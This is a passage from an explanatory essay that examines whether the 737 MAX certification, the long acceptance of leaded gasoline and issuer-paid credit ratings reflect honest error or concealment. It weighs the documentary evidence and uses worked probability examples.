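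In June 2016, about ten weeks after the redesign, MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft. The engineer who had asked about the sensor recommended logging the problem so that someone would have to resolve it. Another engineer asked what would happen if the angle reading was wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

In another exchange that month, an engineer came even closer to predicting the crashes. Asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue, he wrote that he didn't think so, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and over time end up badly out of trim. At a meeting two days later, participants concluded that the problem had an "easy fix" and violated no real requirement. Boeing has since said that its experts and pilots considered a faulty sensor and repeated activation, and judged that a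 crew could manage with well-known techniques.

These emails are the best evidence for honest error in the case. Engineers raised the right questions openly, and it's hard to see why someone would lie to a colleague about whether MCAS would shut down. But checking the design documents could have settled that point, and engineers had asked about the sensor twice in six months. Managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the programme's milestones, and confirming the flaw might have meant redesigning the system again. Nobody knows whether the engineers would have looked harder with more time.

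Teal had approved the redesign that March with Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme. In a 2020 interview with the House committee's staff, Teal said he hadn't known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react. He had relied on the programme's engineers, although none of them formally reported to him.

If Teal was telling the truth, he lacked the facts he needed to judge the risk correctly. After two crashes he had an interest in claiming ignorance, though it's also an embarrassing admission for a chief engineer. Boeing had given him restricted stock options as a reward for keeping to the schedule. This doesn't show that he ignored a danger, but asking more questions would have slowed him down.

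### Mark Forkner's messages

Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, dealt with the FAA about manuals and training. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Teal and Leverkuhn approved the more powerful MCAS, he asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", in conditions airline pilots would hardly ever meet. The FAA officials who approved the request didn't learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash, and the committee couldn't establish whether Forkner knew about it when he made the request.

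He seems to have found out in November. In messages that became public in 2019, he told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that it now worked at low speeds. He wrote that he had therefore "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyer said he was describing a faulty simulator, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud.

The word "unknowingly" suggests that his request in March was honest. But in January 2017, two months after the messages, he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another document, the table of differences between the MAX and the previous 737. If he understood by then that MCAS worked at low speeds, he knew that the FAA had accepted his earlier request on a false basis. This is the strongest sign of deliberate concealment before the crashes, but it doesn't show that he thought MCAS was dangerous. He may have thought he was avoiding needless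 paperwork.

His other messages are mostly about training. In 2015 he warned managers that requiring simulator training would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there weren't enough simulators. In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require it. That year he talked one airline out of training its pilots in simulators, and in December he boasted, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

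Messages like these are good evidence of what he cared about, because he didn't expect outsiders to read them. Boeing had also encouraged this attitude by giving his team an award in 2016 for its work on level B training. But in 2018 he left Boeing for Southwest, the first US airline to fly the MAX, which suggests he didn't expect it to crash. This is only weak evidence, because he may not have intended to fly one.

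In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Pierson was worried about tired workers and defects on the production line, not MCAS, so his email doesn't show that anyone had recognised the danger of MCAS, but the episode shows how Boeing treated a serious warning. Pierson got a meeting five weeks later and suggested halting production, as the military would. According to him, the manager replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation. Boeing went on increasing production.

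### An alert that didn't work

The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft had no working alert. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 and missed the problem, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

Boeing found the error in August 2017 and decided to delay the fix until 2020, when it would introduce a new model. It prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. A year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with an alert it knew was broken.

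People at Boeing knew about the fault and kept quiet. But Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the House committee that the aircraft could have met safety rules without the alert. Boeing had to make it work only because it was part of the design the FAA had approved. So the people responsible for the delay may have known they were breaking a rule and thought it didn't matter. It's unclear whether any of them thought about what the alert would mean for MCAS, which depended on the same sensors.

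The alert might not have saved crews who were already facing several warnings, since it wouldn't have mentioned MCAS. It could have been more useful the day before the Lion Air crash, when mechanics had just installed the faulty sensor. The alert would have given them a reason to check the sensor after its first flight.

### Why the inquiries reached different conclusions

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw far more of Boeing's internal correspondence than most investigators did, but they were also building a case for new laws. In the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), its chairman, Peter DeFazio, accused Boeing and the FAA of having "gambled with public safety" between the crashes. The staff made the same accusation and wrote that Boeing had "knowingly deceived" Lion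 Air's pilots about the broken alert. They were less sure about MCAS itself, writing that it was "difficult to know" whether the company had meant to deceive pilots about the system or had shown poor judgment.

Other investigators agreed that FAA specialists didn't understand MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign regulators, found that Boeing hadn't updated some certification documents after the redesign, and that separate groups at the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. The panel thought specialists who knew the details would probably have asked for a separate study, which would have revealed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that Boeing had presented MCAS early on as a change to speed trim, so the FAA hadn't paid it much attention.

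These findings don't settle whether Boeing wanted the FAA to stay uninformed. A large company can send incomplete documents to the wrong offices without planning to. The 2013 minutes show that some employees planned to make MCAS sound minor, but not that those employees caused every later gap in what the FAA was told. Boeing says it told the FAA several times about the wider speed range, and that FAA staff saw the new version on test flights.

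Accident investigators put more weight on design and on assumptions about pilots. Indonesian investigators criticised the use of a single sensor and explained that pilots who hadn't heard of MCAS could mistake it for ordinary speed trim. They also found that photographs meant to prove that a sensor had been repaired properly showed a different aircraft, so Boeing wasn't the only one at fault. Ethiopia's interim report also traced MCAS's repeated activations to false sensor readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) questioned how manufacturers predict how pilots will react when several alarms go off at once.

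The accident investigators' account looks more favourable to honest error than the congressional findings, partly because accident investigators try to prevent another crash and don't usually assign blame. They therefore had less reason to ask why someone had left a sentence out of a manual. If they say little about concealment, that is only weak evidence that there was none. The NTSB's criticism does support one part of Boeing's defence, since the whole industry used similar assumptions about pilots.

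Boeing and the FAA may well be right that the certification complied with the rules. An FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no violations. However, the rules didn't require Boeing to report the test pilot's slow reaction, so the company could comply while knowing something important that the FAA didn't.

### Between the crashes

Investigators quickly identified MCAS as a major factor in the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018, so Boeing and the FAA could no longer treat a dangerous MCAS failure as purely theoretical. On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on what to do if a false sensor reading pushed the nose down, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document named MCAS, although the FAA had included it in a draft of its directive before deleting it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November,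 after they had asked about it.

The FAA estimated in December how dangerous the aircraft would be if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. Under the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, analysts estimate how many times a fault will occur over all the hours the fleet will fly, then multiply this by the chance that the fault causes a crash and by the number of people likely to die. They forecast as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths, or about 190 per crash, which is roughly a full aircraft.

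The FAA saw this forecast and let the MAX keep flying, perhaps because most of those crashes would have come much later, when airlines had many more of the aircraft. If the fleet flew for 30 years and was on average ten times as large as it was that winter, fifteen crashes would mean one every two years. At the same rate per aircraft, the much smaller fleet of that winter would have one every 20 years, or about a 2 percent chance of a crash in any five months. An official could have thought this acceptable while Boeing worked on the software. According to Aviation Week, the FAA and Boeing agreed that MCAS needed changes but thought the November directive was enough in the meantime.

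The fleet's record so far suggested a much higher risk. Over 17 months the fleet had grown from nothing to a little under 250 aircraft, and one had crashed. If the fleet grew steadily, that is equivalent to one crash every eight or nine months for a fleet of 250, or about a 45 percent chance of another within five months. A single crash is very weak evidence, so the true rate could have been far lower, and the directive should have made pilots better prepared. But anyone who relied on the 2 percent figure had to be confident that crews would nearly always react correctly, and Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its own test pilots had failed to do so.

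The forecast went to an FAA board that decides whether a fault makes an aircraft unsafe. It's less clear how much senior officials knew about it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff a year later that he wasn't familiar with the details and hadn't heard about the ten-second test, although newspapers had covered it widely by then. If his account is accurate, either his office didn't get the information to him or he didn't read it, so he never weighed the danger or decided to accept it.

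The FAA learned more that winter. In December Boeing admitted that it hadn't repeated its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful, and that it had never tested in a simulator how a combination of failures leading to an unwanted MCAS activation would affect pilots. In January an FAA office began reviewing how the agency had certified the system. The office's draft implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were wrong, but senior managers were still reading it when the second aircraft crashed. The FAA has replied that it acted immediately after the first crash on the information it had, and that it didn't have the data to justify grounding the MAX.

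Three months after 189 people died on an aircraft whose pilots had never been told that MCAS existed, Boeing was still resisting more training. On 30 January 2019 it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals remained valid. It proposed level A training, for which pilots would only have to read about the system. On 1 March the FAA warned Boeing that the software changes might require more than level A.

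Boeing's letter is difficult to explain as honest error, because a company that had simply overestimated pilots should have become less confident after a crew failed to recover. Motivated reasoning explains it better, because Boeing could blame the airline's maintenance or the crew and keep its original conclusion. That blame had some basis, since Lion Air had a poor safety record and another crew had saved the same aircraft. Indifference is also possible, but a second crash was likely to cost Boeing far more than the discount it had promised Southwest, so a purely selfish company that expected one would have had good reason to ground the aircraft itself. Individual managers with bonuses and deadlines may have weighed the risk differently.

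On 10 March the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, as the directive had instructed. By then the aircraft was so fast and so far out of trim that they could hardly turn the hand wheel that moves the stabilizer. They switched the electric trim back on to try to raise the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

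## Leaded gasoline and the burden of proof

Within about two months of the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had a forecast of how many more people might die. Health officials went about forty years without a comparable forecast for leaded gasoline. The companies that sold it paid for most of the research on its safety, and officials let sales continue because nobody had proved that the fuel harmed the public.

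Whether the companies knew of the danger depends on which danger one means, because there were three separate claims about tetraethyl lead, the liquid they added to gasoline.

| Claim | State of knowledge in 1925 | Evidence that settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated tetraethyl lead kills the people who make it | At least 11 workers had died | The deaths themselves |
| Lead from car exhausts harms the public | Experts suspected it, but nobody had tested it properly | Measurements of air and blood from the 1960s, and later health studies |
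| Small amounts of lead impair children who don't look ill | Nobody had studied it | Research on children's teeth and schoolwork from the 1970s |

Drivers bought a very dilute product. *Exhaust Gases From Engines Using Ethyl Gasoline*, a report for the US Bureau of Mines by Sayers, Fieldner and colleagues (1924), put the lead compound at about 0.06 percent of the fuel by volume. Deaths among workers who breathed concentrated vapour therefore didn't prove that traces of lead dust would hurt a pedestrian.

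Even the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson confused the two. In October 1924 he told newspapers that one faulty car could cause "gas poisoning and mania" along Fifth Avenue. Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, explains that General Motors had told Henderson two years earlier that cars would carry undiluted tetraethyl lead in a second tank. Henderson corrected himself within days and from then on warned about slow poisoning by dust.

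### Before and after the first sale

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from the new fuel would probably hang low over busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, an assistant surgeon general wanted the service to run experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them objected that a study might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. Ordinary use is a poor test for a poison that builds up over years, though it can expose one that kills quickly.

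The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chairman of DuPont, which was going to make the additive, whether anyone had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research at General Motors, replied on 30 December that the companies had given the question very serious consideration, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He still expected the average street to contain too little lead for anyone to detect. Sales began about a month later.

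According to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005), Midgley estimated in March 1923 that leaded gasoline could win a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. He expected a large gain, and he had no measurements to support his low estimate of the risk.

The companies did look for someone to study the fuel. Henderson said they had approached him in 1922 and dropped the matter after he asked for freedom to investigate. They turned instead to the Bureau of Mines, a government agency. General Motors paid for the work under a contract that became stricter over time. In September 1923 the bureau was fairly free to report its final conclusions, though it had agreed not to give the press progress reports. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company "for comment and criticism", and two months later the newly formed Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive,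 gained the right to approve them. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case one leaked.

A favourable finding can still be true when the sponsor holds a veto of this kind, and Rosner and Markowitz don't report that Ethyl ever used its veto to suppress a finding. But a veto can make a favourable finding weaker evidence when a company sponsors several studies, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is an even chance that a product is harmless, and that a competent study finds no danger 90 percent of the time if the product is harmless and 20 percent of the time if it's dangerous. After one reassuring study that would have been published whatever it found, the chance that the product is harmless is 82 percent. If the company can run five studies and publish only a reassuring one, that chance is just 60 percent, because even a dangerous product would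 pass at least one of the five about two thirds of the time. A reader who sees only the published study can't tell which of these situations produced it.

### Deaths at the refineries

In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began hallucinating and became violent. Five died within days. According to Rosner and Markowitz, 35 others in the workforce of 49 became severely ill. Men had already died at a DuPont plant in New Jersey and at General Motors' site in Dayton, Ohio. Estimates of the total number of deaths range from 11 to at least 17, partly because no government agency had compiled a list.

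At a press conference Midgley washed his hands in what he said was tetraethyl lead and claimed that workers had been injured because they ignored instructions. He had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning. Kovarik suspects the liquid was harmless glycerine, which would make the demonstration dishonest rather than foolish.

The deaths at Bayway are hard to explain as honest error. DuPont engineers had visited the plant that September and found its safety precautions "grossly inadequate", but Standard Oil dismissed their warnings. Workers called the additive "loony gas" and held mock funerals for men who volunteered to make it. Someone at Standard Oil may have sincerely thought the process was under control, but they would have had to ignore the people who knew it best.

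The Bureau of Mines released its preliminary report just after the fifth death. It called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the test animals' cages well ventilated and hadn't let lead dust accumulate. Despite the report, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline.

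### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and two weeks later Cumming brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. He had no power to ban the fuel. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) show how little anyone could prove.

Henderson estimated how much lead people would inhale from the carbon monoxide in city air, since engines emit the two together. He calculated that a person who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead if every engine emitted all the lead it burned. He cited an estimate that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub, a Harvard physician, calculated that adding lead to all the country's gasoline would spread 50,000 tons of lead a year. He wasn't certain that this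 would poison people, but he wanted proof that it wouldn't before sales resumed.

Hamilton thought factories could control lead, though never perfectly. But she asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" She urged chemists to find another additive. She said that during the First World War, British chemists had replaced a toxic aircraft varnish after 12 deaths, while the country was desperate for planes.

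Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. He said that only facts, not fears, should make the company abandon it. Robert Kehoe, a physician who had examined workers and animals for Ethyl, took the same position and promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, distribution of leaded gasoline "will be discontinued from that moment".

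Most of the dispute was about what to do while nobody knew whether leaded gasoline was safe. Henderson wrote elsewhere that a substance like tetraethyl lead should stay off the market until someone had proved it harmless. Most public health officials disagreed. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said nothing in big-city health statistics would justify a ban. Much depended on which side had to prove its case, as it did on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

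Vaughan's statistics were weak evidence of safety, though. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, explained that lead causes anaemia and vague ill health in many more people than it obviously poisons. Henderson thought not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case. Exhaust could therefore have been making people ill even if the illness didn't appear in city records.

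A strict version of Henderson's rule would have kept many useful products off the market, because nobody can prove that a substance is harmless in every amount and to every person. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, made this objection in a private letter. He agreed with a colleague who thought lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, which he didn't mention when he defended the fuel in an unsigned editorial in the association's journal.

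### What 252 men could show

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of independent experts and to pay for its work entirely from public funds. The committee studied 252 men in Ohio. Of these, 134 were drivers or garage workers who had used leaded gasoline for up to about two years, 57 did similar work with ordinary gasoline, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. The committee found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious signs of lead poisoning among the men who used leaded gasoline.

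In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that the states regulated it. Ethyl resumed sales, and within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

A study of this size could easily have missed a serious problem. If exposure at work visibly poisoned one person in 200, there would be a 51 percent chance of finding no cases among 134 exposed men. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, had counted more than 760,000 drivers, garage workers and filling station staff whom the fuel might affect directly. At the same rate, about 3,800 of them would be poisoned. The study also included no children and couldn't detect harm that took more than two years to appear.

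In the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), the committee wrote that longer experience might reveal poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Cumming to ask Congress for money. The committee thought researchers could use the "exact methods now available" to track the effects as more people used the fuel.

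The committee's estimate of the public's exposure was even weaker. An Ethyl laboratory had reported that about 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine. One member used this figure to make a "very tentative" estimate that people would breathe far less lead than it takes to poison them. He had no measurements from real streets. Kovarik points out that an engine can't keep storing most of the lead from its fuel, so the laboratory's result would have applied only at first.

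The government never carried out the further studies. Kehoe wrote that since there was no evidence of immediate danger, research should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the supervision of the Public Health Service. For the next forty years, most of the research came from Kehoe and his associates. He was medical director of Ethyl, a professor at the University of Cincinnati, and director of a laboratory there named after Charles Kettering. Kettering was the General Motors executive who had overseen Midgley's work and become Ethyl's president.

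### Kehoe's argument

Kehoe began by claiming that lead is natural in the human body. At the 1925 conference he had reported finding it in men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had ever sold leaded gasoline. The result surprised him, and other experts didn't believe it. Aub said normal people had no lead in their excretions, and Edsall thought Kehoe's laboratory must have made a technical mistake. But Kehoe was probably right that ordinary people carried lead. He concluded that they always had, because lead occurs in soil, food and water.

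He then argued that the body can cope with lead because it excretes lead as well as absorbing it, so someone with a steady intake should eventually excrete as much as they absorb. By his figures, people took in about a third of a milligram a day from food and drink and as little as a twentieth of that from the air.

He argued from this that lead does no harm below a certain level. Volunteers in his laboratory ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years. He set the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which he expected noticeable symptoms.

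Finally, Kehoe compared the public's lead levels with the threshold. Ordinary people were well below it, so he concluded that leaded gasoline was no danger to them. Anyone who disagreed had to show that it had harmed someone.

Parts of this argument were reasonable. Many substances are harmless in small amounts, and finding a poison in someone's blood doesn't prove it has made them ill. But a balance between intake and excretion shows only that the amount in the body has stopped rising, not that it's safe. Kehoe's threshold also depended on symptoms a doctor could notice, so mild damage to a child's ability to learn wouldn't have counted, however common it was.

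His demand for proof was hard to meet because almost nobody else was doing the research. In 1943, Randolph Byers reported that 20 children had behaviour problems after lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered to fund his research and threatened to sue when he refused, and the work did not continue.

### How Patterson and Needleman undid it

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead that forms as uranium decays. Lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He developed much cleaner methods, which showed that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for a natural level of lead. In 1965 he wrote that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount. Measurements of ice and deep-sea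 sediment later confirmed that layers from the industrial era contained far more lead than older ones.

This undermined the first step of Kehoe's argument, because a level of lead can be typical without being natural. It also cast doubt on his comparisons between exposed and unexposed people. If everyone has absorbed lead, this is like testing whether smoking is harmful by comparing people who smoke 30 cigarettes a day with people who smoke 20.

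Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and called it "an example of how wrong one can be", but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified at Senate hearings in 1966, where Kehoe still maintained that his research had settled the question. Patterson lost research funding, and oil industry figures on his university's board of visitors pressed his dean to fire him.

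Patterson hadn't shown that ordinary levels of lead made anyone ill. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, studied that question in the 1970s. Lead stays in the blood for only a limited time, so a blood test can miss a child's past exposure. Needleman and his colleagues instead measured the lead in the baby teeth of about 2,500 schoolchildren. The more lead the teeth contained, the worse the children did on every measure of school performance.

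Poor children often live in more polluted places and have other disadvantages at school. Needleman adjusted for social class and other factors, but no such adjustment is perfect, and scientists who worked with the lead industry emphasized this. In 1982 one of them accused him of manipulating his data. A law firm representing Ethyl later suggested another investigation, which began in 1991. Both inquiries cleared him. More importantly, researchers in other countries found similar results, so the case against low doses no longer depended on one team's adjustments.

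### *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

The first push to remove lead from gasoline was mainly meant to protect catalytic converters and had little to do with children. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 percent cut in several other pollutants from cars. General Motors wanted to achieve this with catalytic converters, but lead ruins them. The company had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer profited from the lead additive.

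In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce lead gradually because of its effects on health. Ethyl sued. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule in 1974 as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reversed that decision in 1976, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The law allowed the agency to restrict fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the judges decided that the agency could do so based on a well-supported judgment about risk, without proof of actual harm.

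This rule fell a little short of what Henderson had wanted. A company could still sell a new additive without first proving it harmless, and the EPA still needed good evidence before restricting one. But Ethyl could no longer defeat a restriction just by pointing out that nobody had proved who had been hurt.

American gasoline contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973. By 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams, and in 1996 Congress's ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect. In the mid-1970s the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996 the average for the whole population was 3.6. Reductions in other sources of lead may account for some of the fall, but similar declines followed in many other countries that phased out leaded fuel.

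The figure of 16.5 was far below Kehoe's threshold of 60 for children, but above the level of 10 that American health officials adopted in the early 1990s to define childhood lead poisoning. By the later standard, the average small child in the 1970s had lead poisoning. Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or roughly 2.6 points per person. That total includes lead from paint and other sources, and it assumes that results from studies of children apply to a whole population. The World Bank estimated in 1996 that the health savings from phasing out leaded gasoline would be more than ten times the cost.

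### Whether not looking was an error

Historians disagree about how far profit explains all this. Kovarik puts the most weight on the alternatives to lead. In April 1925 Midgley told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that would stop engine knock. But he had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also reduced it, and he called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. A few months after the conference, Howard wrote privately that benzene blends prevented knock at least as well as Ethyl's fuel.

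Midgley's public claim was false, and he knew enough to recognize that. But this doesn't show he thought exhaust lead was dangerous. The alternatives had problems too. Howard pointed out at the conference that benzene was also a cumulative poison, although much of the gasoline sold in Baltimore already contained it. Alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel, while a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon. An honest company could have said that lead was cheapest, which would have raised the question of how much it was worth paying to avoid lead.

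The more charitable reading is that the science of the 1920s wasn't good enough. Aub's group had needed several months to learn how to recover all the lead from bone. Older methods could mistake manganese for lead, and the country's best experts couldn't agree on whether healthy people had any lead in them. Nobody could reasonably have expected these experts to discover the small effects on learning that Needleman found fifty years later. Rosner and Markowitz accept that the evidence was ambiguous, but they blame the committee for agreeing to a short study that couldn't answer a long-term question. They think the committee's members couldn't separate their science from the demands of an economy built around cars.

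The limits of the science are a better excuse for failing to find harm to children in 1926 than for failing to keep looking. The committee had said existing methods were good enough for a longer study. Researchers could have measured the air on busy streets and examined the same garage workers every few years. Sales could have continued during the study, so it would have cost very little compared with Midgley's forecast of $36 million a year.

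Failing to run a study can still be an honest error, because people who are sure that a product is safe see little point in testing it. Some evidence suggests that Ethyl's founders were sure. Decades later, Howard recalled Midgley's remark that everyone was already exposed to lead, even in Dayton's drinking water. Howard said such facts had seemed "so simple and obvious" that they settled the problem. He was defending himself, but the memory is believable. It also sounds like motivated reasoning, since the same facts could have made the founders worry about adding more lead.

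The way the companies arranged their research points more towards strategic ignorance. General Motors wanted the Bureau of Mines to do the work because it expected people to distrust a private study, yet it demanded control over what the bureau published. A company confident of a good result would have gained more from leaving the bureau alone. Kettering's stated reason for the demand was that newspapers might print scare stories before the results were final. That could explain a ban on progress reports, but not a veto over the finished work.

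The Public Health Service had no profits to protect, but it didn't do the research either. It had no money for a study in 1922, and after 1926 it let the industry take over the research. Its failure looks more like weakness and misplaced trust than indifference, though it left the public just as exposed.

Ethyl's later conduct is harder to excuse. Kehoe had promised in 1925 that the company would stop selling leaded gasoline if anyone showed a real hazard. By the time Ethyl sued the EPA, Patterson had published his findings and the Surgeon General had set a lead limit for children at half the level Kehoe used for adults. Ethyl could still say that nobody had proved harm from exhaust at ordinary levels, but it had spent almost fifty years funding Kehoe, who said there was no harm to find.

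## Certifiers paid or employed by the firms they certify

Ethyl was able to pay for most of the research on leaded gasoline because no law required an independent test. Mortgage securities and airliners were checked more formally. Many investors would buy a security only if a rating agency had graded it, and an airline can fly a new model only after the FAA has certified it. But the banks that sold the securities paid the agencies, and Boeing employed many of the people who approved the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf.

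### How a pool of loans earned a AAA rating

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade debts by their risk of going unpaid, from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB. Investors used to pay for these grades, but Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. This arrangement is called issuer-pays.

The top tranche of a mortgage pool is the last to lose money, but it must be almost certain to avoid losses to earn a AAA rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) puts one agency's standard at no more than a 0.08 percent chance of loss over seven years. The size of the tranche that can meet this standard depends heavily on whether the loans tend to default together.

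Suppose a pool holds ten equal loans, each with a 10 percent chance of defaulting within seven years, and a defaulted loan pays nothing. The top tranche covers 60 percent of the pool, so it loses money only if at least five loans default. Suppose also that house prices have a 20 percent chance of falling during those seven years. In the table, each loan's overall chance of default stays at 10 percent, and only the effect of a fall in prices varies.

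| Default rate when prices fall | Default rate otherwise | Correlation between defaults | Chance that the top 60% loses money | Largest tranche that could be AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.16% | 50% of the pool |
| 20% | 7.5% | 0.03 | 0.7% | 40% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 0.25 | 7.3% | 20% |

The pool's expected loss is the same in every row. Higher correlation moves risk from the lower tranches to the top one, making the top tranche about 45 times as likely to lose money. Real pools held far more loans, and lenders recovered part of each debt, so real AAA tranches were larger than in this example.

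Bankers then repeated the process with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), pools of bonds, company loans or tranches of mortgage securities that they cut into new tranches. Griffin and Tang found that 84 percent of the rated value of CDOs was AAA, compared with 12 percent for corporate bonds.

The bank proposed the structure and could run the agency's own software beforehand to see what rating the structure was likely to get. The two sides could then negotiate the assumptions. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

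### Shopping for ratings

A seller who can choose among rating agencies can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this idea to explain why a system that began in the 1970s seemed to cause little trouble for so long. In their model, each agency's estimate is right on average, but the seller publishes only the most favourable one. The agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so the seller gains little by choosing among them, but they disagree more about complex assets, which makes choosing more profitable.

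For example, suppose two agencies estimate a security's chance of default, and their errors are independent and typically about 1 percentage point. The lower estimate will be about 0.6 points too low on average. If the errors are typically 4 points, it will be about 2.3 points too low, or 3.4 with a third agency. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the seller had asked, but sellers didn't have to tell them. Ethyl's veto over research could bias the published evidence in the same way.

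Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, consider agencies that may lie. In their model, an agency that receives bad news about a security can still rate it highly and collect the fee, but its reputation will suffer if the security defaults. The agency gains from lying whenever

F > q × d × R

Here F is the fee, q is the chance that the bad news is correct, d is the chance that a bad security defaults, and R is the value of the lost reputation. Suppose F is $1 million, R is $50 million and q is 0.8. If an agency expects 10 percent of bad securities to default, the expected cost of lying is $4 million, which exceeds the fee, so the agency tells the truth. If a boom reduces the expected default rate to 2 percent, the cost falls to $800,000 and lying becomes profitable. Booms may also bring in more investors who take ratings at face value, which raises the fee an agency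 can charge for a good rating.

Such an agency is a clear case of indifference, because it knows the security is bad. Bolton and colleagues found that a more accurate credit model could make the agency more or less honest, because it makes an inflated rating both more valuable and easier to expose. Competition can make matters worse, because a second agency gives the seller another chance to get a good rating.

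Bolton and colleagues cite research showing that mortgage ratings were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. That fits their model, but it would also happen if honest agencies had become too optimistic about house prices.

### What the agencies did

S&P's switch to charging bond issuers for ratings is the cleanest test of whether it matters who pays. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, in July 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

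The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, far too small to turn a bad bond into a AAA one. The comparison also can't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P might have been too strict when investors were paying. But the pattern is hard to explain without the fees, because a general change in the bond market should have affected Moody's ratings too.

Griffin and Tang compared the ratings of 916 CDOs, a type of security that failed in the crisis, with the results of the rating agency's own model. The CDOs were issued between 1997 and 2007, and the data came from one of the three main agencies. In 84 percent of the adjustments the researchers identified, the agency had made the AAA portion larger than its model's result. On average, it added 12.1 percent of the deal to that portion.

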